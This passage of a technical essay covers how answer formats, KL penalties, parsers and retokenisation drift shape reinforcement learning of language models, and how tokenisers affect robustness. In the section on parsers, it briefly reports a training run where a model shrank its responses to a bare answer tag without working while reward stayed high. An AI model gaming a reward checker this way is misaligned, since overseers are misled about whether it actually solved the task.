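So at the optimum, equally rewarded variants keep exactly the ratio they had in the reference model. With the starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and β = 0.5, the optimal probabilities are 0.657, 0.328 and 0.015. Accuracy rises from 90 to 98.5 percent, and X is still twice as likely as Y. Without the penalty, that ratio has almost doubled by the time training reaches a similar accuracy.

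Before RLVR, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising reward alone inevitably makes a language model's distribution collapse.

Because the optimum preserves the ratio between equally rewarded formats, a format that was rare before training stays rare relative to a common one. *SAGE* (2026) points out that the optimum raises the probability of a rare correct completion only in proportion to its starting value. This is part of what GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) mean by the title *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They show that when the penalty is weak and correct answers earn equal rewards, the optimum tends to be concentrated. A weak penalty also magnifies small differences in reward. With β = 0.01, a reward that is 0.05 higher multiplies a completion's probability relative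 to the other completion by e⁵, or about 148.

Training may also stop long before the optimum. The penalty in effect subtracts β × log(p / p_ref) from each outcome's reward, and this deduction grows as a format rises above its reference share. In the last row of the table above, the pull back towards the reference ratio would be about 0.27β. With β = 0.01, that is 0.0027, more than three times the push of 0.0008 towards X. With β = 0.001, it is about 0.0003, so X would keep gaining.

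In practice the software charges the penalty token by token. For each sampled token, *DeepSeekMath* calculates

p_ref / p − log(p_ref / p) − 1

which is zero when the probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. A line break whose probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9 incurs a charge of 0.072, and so does a number in the answer that moves by the same amount. The penalty protects formatting and content alike.

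### Which format wins

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch so that they knew exactly which formats the models had seen. The training text included three collections of solved mathematics problems. The solutions in TinyGSM are in a plain style of Python, those in OpenMathInstruct1 are in a different style of code, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary English. They then ran reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. They mainly used PPO, the older method from which GRPO derives.

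A model with 150 million parameters that had seen all three collections switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within one pass over the problems. Its accuracy rose most during the switch, but the chance that at least one of 64 attempts was correct had fallen slightly by the end of training. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 left some solutions in English and kept that chance stable, with about the same accuracy on a single attempt. The direction of this effect matches the KL calculation, though removing the penalty also gave similar performance.

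Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model converge on the format it used most at the start. One model began with 62 percent of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28 percent in the TinyGSM style, but converged on TinyGSM, whose solutions were more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the training text, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate, but this model converged on OpenMathInstruct1. Its accuracy fell towards the end and finished below the first model's. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode of reinforcement learning.

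The first result is easy to explain, because a more accurate format gets a larger average advantage, which can make up for a smaller share. The second is harder to explain, but the model may have improved faster in the format it practised more, until that format overtook the other. Results from models with a billion parameters are harder still to explain. One of these models converged on English solutions, although they started with the smallest share and were less accurate than TinyGSM at first.

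The KL-penalised optimum doesn't explain why the convergence is so complete. With a weak penalty, each format's share at the optimum would be proportional to its original share of correct completions. In a hypothetical case where the 62 percent format was right 10 percent of the time and the 28 percent format 30 percent of the time, their final shares would be about 42 and 58 percent. The convergence must therefore come from the way training proceeds, including the improvement within each format.

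These formats differ in substance, since writing a program and explaining in English are different ways to solve a problem. Quotation marks come closer to a pure formatting difference. A model trained only on TinyGSM at first mixed single and double quotation marks around its docstrings (the descriptive text at the start of a Python function), then settled on one kind during reinforcement learning. Python treats the two the same, so the choice should not have directly affected the reward. This is one feature of one small model, but it is what we would expect if sampling frequency or noise can determine which of two equally good formats a model adopts.

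The result also depends on the algorithm. GRPO led to the same convergence as PPO but was less stable, and accuracy often collapsed briefly. A third method, which repeatedly fine-tuned the original model on its correct solutions, shifted the formats only mildly.

### When the parser rewards the format

So far, the program has accepted every format. A real reward function has to extract the answer first, and if it can't, it counts even a correct answer as wrong, as happens in benchmarks.

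Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Their reward required the right number inside a wrapper, either answer tags or a LaTeX box. They measured strict accuracy, which counts right answers only if they are in the wrapper, and lenient accuracy, which counts them with or without it. The third column gives the share of responses with a valid wrapper, whether or not the answer is right.

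| Model | Strict (%) | Lenient (%) | Wrapper present (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| After short training | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |
| Untrained, with added formatting features | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After 2,000 more steps | 40.8 | 40.8 | 98.3 |

Strict accuracy more than tripled in the short run, while lenient accuracy rose by 3.3 points, well within the margin of error. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy times the wrapper rate, so almost all of the early gain came from using the wrapper more often. In one example, the untrained model correctly worked out the answer 7 but left it outside the tags, while the trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and added the tags.

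The equation for outcome ratios shows why the wrapper spreads so fast. If we treat the averages in the first row as the probabilities for a single question, wrapped correct answers have probability 0.05 and unwrapped correct answers 0.225. The average reward is 0.05, so wrapped correct answers have an advantage of 0.95, while unwrapped correct answers have an advantage of −0.05, the same as wrong answers. The log-ratio moves towards the wrapper at 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.225 × 0.05 ≈ 0.059, twice the rate in the earlier example, although the wrapped form starts much rarer.

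To see what had changed inside the model, Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal vectors into features that people can often interpret. They trained it on data from all stages of the model's training so that each feature kept its meaning throughout. The features that grew most responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX blocks, and breaks between paragraphs or steps. Those that shrank included features for the people, objects and units in the problems. About 86 percent of the growth happened in the first 50 training steps. When the researchers added the growing features to the model from before reinforcement learning, they got the results in the third row of the table.

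Features for answer delimiters grew, as expected, because the reward required a wrapper. Features for paragraph breaks also grew, although the reward didn't require the breaks. Paragraph breaks may help the model reason, or they may have been common in the completions that earned rewards. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Similar features grew in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but tests of whether the features caused the behaviour were inconclusive in those models.

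Longer training did more than fix the format. In the evaluation for the last row, lenient accuracy rose by about 11 points from the untrained model's 30.0 percent, but strict accuracy rose by more than three times as much.

A parser can also reward an unintended format. In another run, the average response to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because the model had learned to write a bare answer tag without any working. It still wrote solutions of normal length for problems outside the training set.

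### The answer format and the measured gain

The answer format an evaluator requests also changes the starting score, and a low starting score makes the gain from training look larger. Shi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K before and after reinforcement learning with GRPO on the same type of problem, requesting the answer either in a LaTeX box or in answer tags.

| Test | Answer format | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
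|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Box | 73.8 | 79.8 | 6.0 |
| GSM8K | Tags | 66.5 | 81.4 | 14.9 |
| MATH-500 | Box | 44.0 | 49.3 | 5.3 |
| MATH-500 | Tags | 42.2 | 48.1 | 5.9 |

On GSM8K, the gain is two and a half times as large with tags as with boxes, although the final scores are close. Shi and colleagues attribute the lower starting score with tags to Qwen2.5's extensive earlier training with boxes. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B did slightly better with tags on GSM8K, so no format is a neutral baseline for every model.

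Mixing formats between the two measurements is even riskier. Qwen's report gives 73.2 percent on GSM8K for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, measured with boxes. Shi and colleagues measured 47.4 percent with tags after GRPO training on a different set of mathematics problems. About 28 percent of this apparent 25.8-point loss comes from the change of format, and the rest from training on the other problems.

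Solved examples in the prompt give a fairer baseline because they show the untrained model which format to use. In Du and colleagues' tests, they raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6 to 74.8 percent, while the trained model reached 76.0 percent without examples. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0 to 45.2 percent, while the trained model reached 61.4 percent. Examples could therefore replace nearly all of the measured gain from training on GSM8K, but only about a third of it on MATH-500.

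## When sampled text is re-encoded before training

The policy gradient averages over token sequences the model has sampled. In many training systems, one program samples the completions and another, the trainer, computes the updates. If the sampling program passes on only the text, the trainer must re-encode it, and the new tokens may not match the sampled ones. *No More Retokenization Drift*, a 2025 blog post from vLLM, a program for running language models, named this mismatch retokenisation drift.

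The post gives the example of a model that writes the word "HAVING":

1. The model samples "H" and then "AVING".
2. The sampling program decodes the two tokens and returns the text "HAVING".
3. The trainer encodes the text and gets "HAV" and "ING".
4. The trainer computes the gradients for "HAV" and "ING", multiplies them by the advantage and updates the model.

Suppose the model gave "HAV" a probability of 0.90 and "H" 0.01, and the completion has an advantage of 1. Training on the sampled tokens would produce a gradient of +0.99 for the logit of "H" and −0.90 for "HAV". Training on the re-encoded tokens produces −0.01 for "H" and +0.10 for "HAV". Both signs are reversed, so the update slightly lowers the logit of "H", the sampled token. The trainer also scores the rest of the completion as if it followed "HAV" and "ING", although the model generated it after "H" and "AVING".

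Training on single responses can avoid re-encoding, because the trainer can get the tokens directly from the sampling program. Re-encoding is more likely with agents, which are models that work on a task over several turns, calling tools such as a command line and reading the results. The software that runs an agent, called a harness, usually exchanges messages with the model as text and resends the whole conversation every turn.

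### Three sources of drift

The "HAVING" case arises because a string can have several encodings. In another example, from NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections*, a model samples "Ski" and "nny", but the encoder returns either the single token "Skinny" or the pair "Skin" and "ny".

Tool calls are a second source of mismatches, because the harness converts the model's call into a data structure and later writes it out again as text, often with different formatting. In an example from LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind*, the model writes a call in compact JSON, and the rewritten version has a space after every colon and comma. Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026) describes a case where "false" comes back as "False". The vLLM post adds that some parsers repair invalid JSON, so the model's mistake is missing from the text used for training.

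The third source is the chat template, which turns a list of messages into one text by adding markers and line breaks. Two programs may use different templates for the same model. Qwen3 stops generating at the marker that ends its turn, but its template puts a line break after that marker. Some templates also delete the reasoning that the model wrote before the latest user message. According to LMSYS, this can happen in the middle of a task, because some harnesses label a command's output as a user message.

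Only the first source leaves the text unchanged. Dong and Qin (2026) checked this with a few constructed cases in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* Reapplying a chat template preserved the text in 2 of 6 cases, and rewriting a tool call preserved it in none of 9. Whenever the text stayed the same, so did its tokens. Templates and tool calls therefore mostly create format variants, unlike the "HAVING" example, where the same string has two encodings.

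Developers report that drift causes trouble. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes occasional spikes in the training loss, and *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large open model, calls training on the original tokens critical when sampling and training run at the same time. Neither measures the effect of drift separately from other problems.

### How far a re-encoding moves one update

Dong and Qin measured the effect of changing the tokens without changing the text. They computed two updates from the same copy of the model, using the same batch of eight completions. One update used the sampled tokens, and the other used the same text with some tokens split in two, such as "The" into "T" and "he". The rewards and advantages were identical. Each update consisted of four optimiser steps, and most experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

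For comparison, they computed a third update on a different batch from the same task. They measured the distance between two updates U and V relative to their average length:

c(U, V) = ‖U − V‖ / [½(‖U‖ + ‖V‖)]

Their main result is a ratio of two such distances, each averaged over many batches:

R = mean c(sampled tokens, split tokens) / mean c(sampled tokens, different batch)

An R of 1 means that splitting tokens changes the update as much as using a different batch does. When Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained on three-digit addition, splitting one random token per completion (about one token in 25) gave R = 0.556. If the updates are of equal length, this corresponds to an angle of roughly 40 degrees between the updates with and without splitting, compared with roughly 70 degrees between updates from different batches.

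R rose with the share of tokens split in all four models:

| Model | 3% split | 10% split | About a third split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

One likely reason for such large effects is that the split pieces are improbable. A model trained on canonical text gives "T" a very low probability where "The" belongs, so the gradient on the logit for "T" is close to 1, compared with nearly zero for a predictable canonical token. A few split tokens could therefore make up a large part of the update, although the experiments did not test this explanation.

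R also varied with the position of the split. With one split per completion, R was 0.715 when the split fell on the earliest possible token and 0.433 when it fell on the latest. An early split changes the context of more tokens, but R still differed when the comparison was between completions with similar shares of their tokens after the first split. The earliest and latest tokens may also be different kinds of word, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of position.

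The effect was smaller but still substantial when training updated every parameter. Averaged over six shares of split tokens, R was 0.511 with full training and 0.764 with LoRA. The effect also remained in a comparison of raw gradients instead of the optimiser's steps, where R was 0.426 for one random split.

### A shared direction across batches

A large change to one update might not matter if the changes from different batches cancelled out. To test this, Dong and Qin subtracted the split-token update from the sampled-token update for each batch and measured how closely these differences aligned across batches. Their alignment score, ρ, is 0 if the differences share no direction on average and 1 if they are identical.

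With LoRA, splitting 3 percent of the tokens gave a ρ of 0.026, splitting 10 percent gave 0.067 and splitting about a third gave 0.145. Splitting only the earliest possible token in each completion gave 0.160. For the differences between ordinary batches, ρ was about 0.01. The 0.026 result is within the noise, but ρ rose with the share of split tokens in all five repetitions.

Even a small ρ can matter over many batches. If d² is the average squared length of a difference, the sum of N differences has a squared length of

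N × d² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The shared part outweighs the rest once N exceeds 1 + 1/ρ, which is about 8 batches for ρ = 0.145. This assumes that the shared direction stays the same as the model changes. The researchers found alignment at several stages of training but did not check whether the direction was the same at each.

Their batches were also smaller than those in most training runs. In a larger batch, random differences between completions average out while the shared effect of re-encoding remains, so R should increase. They estimate that R for one random split would double with about 650 completions per batch, but they haven't tested this.

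### Why reweighting can't repair it

Trainers often correct for a mismatch by reweighting tokens or completions, for example with importance ratios. Dong and Qin proved that, in a simple model, no weights can make two tokenisations produce the same update.

Their example has four strings, "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb". One tokeniser has a token for each string, and the other has a token for each letter. Suppose both models initially give the strings probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the sample is "ab".

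The whole-string model has one softmax over all four strings. An update with weight λ raises the logit of "ab" by 0.7λ and lowers the logits of "ba" and "bb" by 0.2λ and 0.1λ. The log-ratio of "ba" to "bb" therefore falls by 0.1λ. If λ = 1, "ba" goes from twice as likely as "bb" to about 1.81 times as likely.

The letter model has one softmax for the first letter, another for the letter after "a", and a third for the letter after "b". Training on a sampled "ab" updates only the first two. The ratio of "ba" to "bb" depends only on the third, so it stays at exactly 2 whatever weights the trainer chooses.

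The two models can therefore agree only if λ is zero. The whole-string model then doesn't change, so the weights in the letter model must be zero as well. The proof covers weights based on length, advantage, importance ratios or clipping. It requires "ba" and "bb" to start with different probabilities, because nonzero updates can match if those probabilities are equal.

In a neural network, contexts share parameters instead of each having a separate softmax table, so an update after "a" can also change the predictions after "b". The proof rules out a general correction in the simple model, but it therefore doesn't show how well a correction might work in a network. In the network experiments, all five training objectives the researchers tried left a large difference, with c between 0.70 and 0.97.

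### How much drift occurs in practice

The experiments split far more tokens than a real system would change. To measure how often re-encoding alters the tokens by itself, Dong and Qin sampled 2,048 completions per model and task, decoded them and re-encoded the text. The table gives the percentage of completions whose tokens changed.

| Model | Addition | GSM8K | GSM8K with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
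| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.20 | 4.05 | 5.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Re-encoding changed at most 0.08 percent of the tokens, while the smallest share changed in the splitting experiments was nearly 40 times higher. Unlike those experiments, re-encoding mostly merged tokens. It merged tokens that the model had sampled separately in 201 of the 274 altered stretches, and split a token in only 8. There were too few possible merges to test their effect at the same rates as splits, but the effect per changed token seemed similar in size.

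A long agent run is more likely to contain a mismatch than a short response. If 0.39 percent of 200-token responses contain one, and mismatches are independent, about 44 percent of 30,000-token runs would contain at least one, though the share of affected tokens would still be tiny.

Dong and Qin also tested whether splitting tokens affects final accuracy. They trained 18 pairs of models on GSM8K. In each pair, one model trained on the sampled tokens and the other on a version with 10 percent of them split. The model trained on the sampled tokens had higher final accuracy in 14 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the average effect could be zero.

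Their registered plan excluded pairs in which the model trained on sampled tokens scored below 10 percent. This removed two pairs and raised that model's lead to 2.9 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6. Both removed pairs favoured the other model, an outcome the rule makes more likely, so the researchers sensibly give more weight to the result for all 18 pairs. Training was also noisy. When both models in a pair used the sampled tokens and differed only in batch order, the gap in accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

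Each pair trained on a fixed set of completions, whereas reinforcement learning normally keeps sampling new ones. The share of split tokens was also more than 100 times the highest rate in the audit. The results show that an update can be very sensitive to the encoding, but they give little reason to expect a large loss of accuracy from lossless drift at the rates measured. They don't measure the damage from rewritten tool calls and chat templates, which change the text as well as the encoding.

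### Passing token IDs through unchanged

The usual remedy is to keep the sampled token IDs and train on those, an approach called token-in, token-out. vLLM added an option that returns the IDs along with the text. In an agent run, Hugging Face recommends building one long sequence, or trajectory, as the run proceeds:

1. Encode the first prompt and store its tokens.
2. Let the model generate a response, and append the sampled tokens to the sequence.
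3. Decode a copy of the response to find any tool call, and run the tool.
4. Encode only the tool's result and the markers around it, and append those tokens.
5. Give the whole sequence to the model as its next prompt, and repeat from step 2.

A mask records which tokens the model sampled, and the trainer computes gradients only for those. The decoded copy is used only to run the tool. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a training system that works the same way, keeping the original token IDs of earlier responses and encoding only new messages.

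Step 4 can be awkward because the template expects a whole conversation. Hugging Face applies the template to a dummy conversation with and without the tool result, then takes the extra tokens at the end. This works if adding a tool result leaves the earlier tokens unchanged, which was true of 18 of the 19 model families it checked. The exception was Qwen3, whose template removed an empty reasoning block when another message followed. Changing one line of the template fixed this.

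Qwen3's turns are missing a line break at the end. Miles, the training system that LMSYS describes, adds it before the next message so that the sequence matches the format the model expects.

Keeping a continuous sequence also saves computation. If every turn of a five-turn run becomes a separate training sample, the trainer processes the first turn five times, the second four times and so on. Prime Intellect calculates that this takes about three times as much work as one combined sample. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared separate and merged samples on coding tasks. Merging reduced the number of updates over three training steps from 1,185 to 218, and the time from 189.5 to 35.2 minutes.

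Token-in, token-out can introduce a new mismatch between the format used in training and the one users get. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a missing line break or an extra space can significantly degrade the deployed model. To prevent this, the model's developers insert the sampled tokens into the production template after every response and check that the result exactly matches the training text.

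### When the stored tokens are the wrong context

Saving the sampled tokens doesn't guarantee that the trainer has the right prompt for the next response. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example like the earlier one. The model samples "h" and "aving", and the harness sends the word back as text. The server then encodes it as "hav" and "ing", which the model reads before writing its second response.

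The trainer cannot use a single token sequence that is correct for both responses, because the model generated "h" and "aving" in the first response, but its context contained "hav" and "ing" when it generated the second.

The problem disappears if the server gives the stored tokens back to the model, as in the steps above. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a server that does this even when the harness sends text. The server compares the incoming messages with the stored conversation, reuses the stored tokens where they match and encodes only what is new. The comparison has to be strict. Under the loosest built-in setting, two messages match if their roles and visible text agree, even if their tool calls differ, so the trainer could keep a call that isn't in the agent's actual history.

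Polar is a less clear case. He and colleagues list it among the systems that don't substitute stored tokens for the re-encoded ones. But Xu and colleagues describe a merging method that copies each response from the sampled tokens rather than from the next prompt. The trainer therefore computes gradients for the tokens the model sampled, but the context before those tokens could still differ from the context the model had when it sampled them.

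Agent Lightning v1.0 merges two turns only if the second prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as the first prompt and response. Otherwise it starts a new training sample. Drift then adds computation but doesn't give the trainer a false context. In one coding experiment, 36 percent of runs remained a single sample, and the average run produced 2.41 samples. Some of these splits may have other causes, because harnesses also summarise long conversations or start separate conversations for subtasks.

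The splits can also distort training if the trainer treats every sample as a separate attempt. Suppose a successful run with reward 1 is split into three samples, while a failed run with reward 0 remains a single sample. The average reward is 1/2 if each run counts once, but 3/4 if each sample counts once. Counting by sample therefore lowers the successful run's advantage, before any scaling, from 1/2 to 1/4.

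He and colleagues therefore calculate advantages by run and weight each run equally in the loss. In their coding experiment, the best validation score was 38.2 percent with both changes and 35.0 percent with neither. Changing only the advantages gave 33.1 percent, so the evidence for that change alone is weak.

Deliberate edits to the conversation are still difficult to handle. If a harness replaces earlier turns with a summary, Hugging Face suggests treating everything up to the last edit as a prompt and training only on what follows. This keeps the context correct but may exclude most of a long run from training. NVIDIA describes training on edited histories as an open research question.

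### The same tokens with different probabilities

A separate mismatch can occur even when the sampling program and the trainer have identical tokens. The two programs often use different numerical methods, so the same model can give a token slightly different probabilities in each.

The differences can be larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, called experts. In an example from *Miles v0.1*, a small numerical difference causes the sampling program to route a token to experts 2 and 7 while the trainer routes it to experts 2 and 8. The update then changes an expert that was not used to produce the token. One remedy is to record which experts the sampling program used and use the same ones during training.

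Importance ratios can also help when the trainer and the sampling program score the same token sequence. The trainer can weight each token by the probability it assigns to that token, divided by the probability the sampling program assigned. Dong and Qin point out that this correction doesn't directly apply to re-encoded text, because the two programs have different tokens to score.

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems while training an agent with 122 billion parameters. They kept the sampled token IDs and repeated the sampling program's choice of experts. The average gap between the two programs' log-probabilities fell from 0.021 to 0.013. They report only the combined effect, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from keeping the token IDs.

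## What happens when the tokeniser is changed or removed

Most of the experiments so far kept a model's tokeniser fixed and varied the text or its encoding. Researchers can find out how much of the sensitivity comes from the tokeniser by training models that differ only in their tokenisers, or models that read and write single bytes.

### Fourteen models that differ in their tokenisers

For TokSuite, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models with different tokenisers and about a billion parameters each. The models have the same architecture and drew on the same documents in the same order, in English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Tokens shared by several vocabularies started with the same input vectors. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, so models with longer tokens trained on more text. The total was 471 gigabytes for the model with Gemma 2's tokeniser and 100 gigabytes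 for the one with ByT5's, which treats every byte as a token. Four models retrained on equal amounts of text were about as robust as before.

The test starts from easy questions, such as "The capital of France is", that most of the models answer correctly. Native speakers then altered the questions with typos, missing spaces, optional accents and other changes that real users make. The measure is the relative drop in accuracy:

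drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions

The tokenisers treat whitespace in four ways. The table shows the drop from removing the spaces from English questions, and the drop from a styling change that spaces the text out.

| Treatment | What the tokeniser does | Tokenisers | Spaces removed (%) | Text spaced out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
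| Normalised | Turns tabs, line breaks and runs of spaces into one space | mBERT, XGLM | 24, 13 | 59, 61 |
| Learned | Keeps each run together, then lets the training data decide how to divide it | Llama 3.2, GPT-4o, Qwen 3 and five others | 12 to 21 | 53 to 72 |
| Manual | Uses a preset list of tokens for runs of various lengths | Phi-3, Gemma 2 | 18, 15 | 68, 64 |
| Individual | Gives each whitespace character its own token | GPT-2 | 16 | 63 |
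| None | Reads bytes | ByT5 | 18 | 69 |

(The "individual" label is only roughly right for GPT-2, which has a single token for two line breaks.)

How a tokeniser treats whitespace predicts very little here. One of the two normalising tokenisers has the worst result for missing spaces, and the other has one of the best. The tokenisers also differ in vocabulary, training text and splitting rules, so the effect of the whitespace rule can't be isolated from these numbers.

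Normalising whitespace is sure to help when two prompts differ only in the number of consecutive spaces or line breaks, a case neither test covers. The tokeniser produces the same tokens for both prompts, so the model can't respond differently. But it also erases indentation, which makes it unsuitable for Python.

Technical notation caused larger failures. All 14 models recognised m^3 as a unit of volume in plain text, but only eight did when it stood between the dollar signs that LaTeX uses for mathematics. Adding braces around the 3 reduced the count to two, and adding spaces inside the braces left it there. The drop therefore came from the dollar signs and braces, although Altıntaş and colleagues take the result as a sign that trivial whitespace differences can be catastrophic.

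### How much of the drop depends on the tokeniser

Accuracy fell by an average of 24 percent across all the alterations. TokenMonster was the most robust tokeniser, with a drop of 17 percent, while the other 13 had drops of 22 to 27 percent. TokenMonster has only 32,000 tokens and learned them from English alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that its consistency helps, because it treats "hello" and "␣hello" as the same word.

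TokenMonster also had the lowest accuracy on the original questions, 76 percent against an average of 84, so its accuracy had less room to fall. This probably explains only a little of its lead. The questions had four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. TokenMonster lost roughly a quarter of its accuracy above that level, while the model with Llama 3.2's tokeniser lost more than a third.

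The order of the other 13 tokenisers is much less meaningful. When the researchers retrained the Llama 3.2 version from different random starting points, its average drop varied from 24 to 27 percent, a spread more than half as wide as that among the 13 tokenisers.

The paper concludes that the tokeniser matters more for robustness than model size or the amount of training. Its controlled test supports the claim about size, since versions with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters had drops of 26, 26 and 22 percent. The claim about training is harder to accept. The TokSuite model with Qwen 3's tokeniser had a drop of 26 percent, while Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B-Base had a drop of 11, a larger gap than the one between the best and worst tokenisers in the suite. Both models use the same tokeniser, so something else must account for the gap, but they differ in size, data and training method,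 and this comparison can't separate those effects.

### Adding spaces to code

Programs are useful for studying formatting because a computer can check whether a formatting change affects what a program does. Most spaces around operators have no effect. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) used 18 rules that add such spaces and six that change the style of names, for example from `sortedLst` to `sorted_lst`. It applied one rule at a time to Java and Python programs, then asked nine models to fix, explain or translate them.

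The study measured sensitivity, the share of altered programs for which the model's output changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Sensitivity averaged 8.3 percent for changes to spacing and 9.3 percent for changes to names. Accuracy moved less because changes in opposite directions cancel out. With a space after every operator, average accuracy on the Java tasks fell from 49.7 to 46.8 percent. Llama 3 8B dropped from 43.2 to 34.9 percent, but Qwen2.5-Coder 32B only dropped from 70.4 to 70.3 percent.

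In one case, adding a space fixed a translation error. The tokeniser had split `.factorial` into ".factor" and "ial", and the model gave the function the wrong name in its translation. With a space after the full stop, the tokens became "." and "␣factorial", and the translation was correct.

The altered programs differ from the originals in their text, although the abstract describes them as differing only in tokenisation. A model could do worse on them just because programmers seldom write that way. Adding a space inside empty brackets was among the most disruptive rules, and Java code on GitHub with that space is about 700 times rarer than code without it. Rarity doesn't explain everything, though, because adding a space between a full stop and a name was also among the most disruptive rules, and in Python that form is 38 percent as common as the usual one.

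The better evidence for the role of tokenisation comes from comparing programs in which a rule changed how at least one name splits into tokens with programs in which every name split the same way as before. The table gives the sensitivity to spacing in each group.

| Model | Every name keeps its pieces (%) | Some name splits differently (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 7.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 5.1 | 7.4 |
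| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 5.8 | 7.1 |

Models are more sensitive to a formatting change when it causes a name to split into different tokens, but most of the sensitivity remains when every name splits the same way as before. The splitting may not explain all of the increase, because longer programs have more names that could split differently and also more places where a rule adds a space.

The effect of splitting words is also hard to isolate in ordinary prose. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models make more mistakes on inputs with words that the tokeniser splits. In 12 of 28 combinations of model and task, the inputs that models got wrong had significantly more split words. A score that also used the probabilities the model assigned to the pieces was significantly higher for wrong answers in 17. But tokenisers mostly split rare words, which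 may be harder for other reasons, and a score based on the model's probabilities partly measures how surprising the word is. Pawar and colleagues call tokenisation a weak cause among many.

### Training on varied encodings

A developer can keep the vocabulary but stop the encoder from always returning the same tokens during training. Kudo introduced this idea for translation models in 2018, under the name subword regularisation. It uses a tokeniser that assigns a probability to each token. The probability of an encoding is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and each time a text comes up in training, the software draws an encoding t with probability

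q(t) = P(t)^α / Σ P(s)^α, over the candidate encodings s of the text

The exponent α controls how much the sampled encodings vary. Suppose a word has three encodings with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With α = 1, the software draws them at those rates. With α = 0.5, the rates become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and with a very large α it nearly always draws the first.

BPE has no such probabilities, so Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita proposed BPE-dropout in 2020. The encoder applies its merges as usual but skips each possible merge with a small probability p. Suppose the only merges that apply to "low" are "l" with "o" and then "lo" with "w". With p = 0.1, the encoder returns "low" 81 percent of the time, "lo" + "w" 9 percent, and three separate letters 10 percent. After training, p is set to zero, which makes the encoder deterministic again.

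Both methods show the model several encodings of one string, so they address the difference between canonical and non-canonical tokens. They should also weaken the prompt boundary problem, which is why DeepSeek used a narrower version of the idea in V3. But they don't change the text itself, so if a line break follows "Answer:" less often than a space does in the training data, the model will still learn that difference.

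Altıntaş and colleagues suggest both methods as candidates for making subword models more robust, but they didn't test them.

### Models that read bytes

A purely byte-level model has one token for each of the 256 possible bytes, plus a few special tokens, so each text has exactly one encoding. The model also avoids the prompt boundary problem, because no token can extend past the end of a prompt.

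Format variants are still different byte sequences, so a byte model's preferences can also change with the format. In the earlier example, a token model gave "␣B" a probability of 0.30 and "␣C" 0.34, but preferred B to C by five to one without the space. A byte model could assign the same probabilities to the same strings. Its first prediction would divide the probability between a space and the letters, and after a space it would favour C over B by 0.34 to 0.30. The byte for "B" is the same with or without the space, which may make it easier for the model to learn one preference for both formats, but the softmax and the chain rule don't require it to.

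TokSuite's byte model fits this account. Its average drop was 22 percent, slightly smaller than the overall average of 24. It did well on English spelling and grammar errors, with a drop of 4 percent against an average of 11, because a typo changes a few bytes instead of breaking a familiar token into odd pieces. It had no advantage on spacing. Removing the spaces from English questions caused a drop of 18 percent, against an average of 17, and hyphenating the text caused a drop of 67 percent, the same as the average.

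Bytes also make sequences longer. The byte model used 4.40 tokens per English word, while Llama 3.2's tokeniser used 1.26, so generating the same text takes about 3.5 times as many steps. In a standard transformer, the computation for comparing every position with every other grows with the square of the sequence length, so it becomes about 12 times as large.

### Grouping bytes into patches

Newer byte models reduce this computation by grouping bytes into patches and running the largest part of the network once per patch. *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) describes one such model, the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), in which a small language model estimates how uncertain the next byte is and these estimates set the patch boundaries. At 8 billion parameters, BLT performed about as well as models that use BPE.

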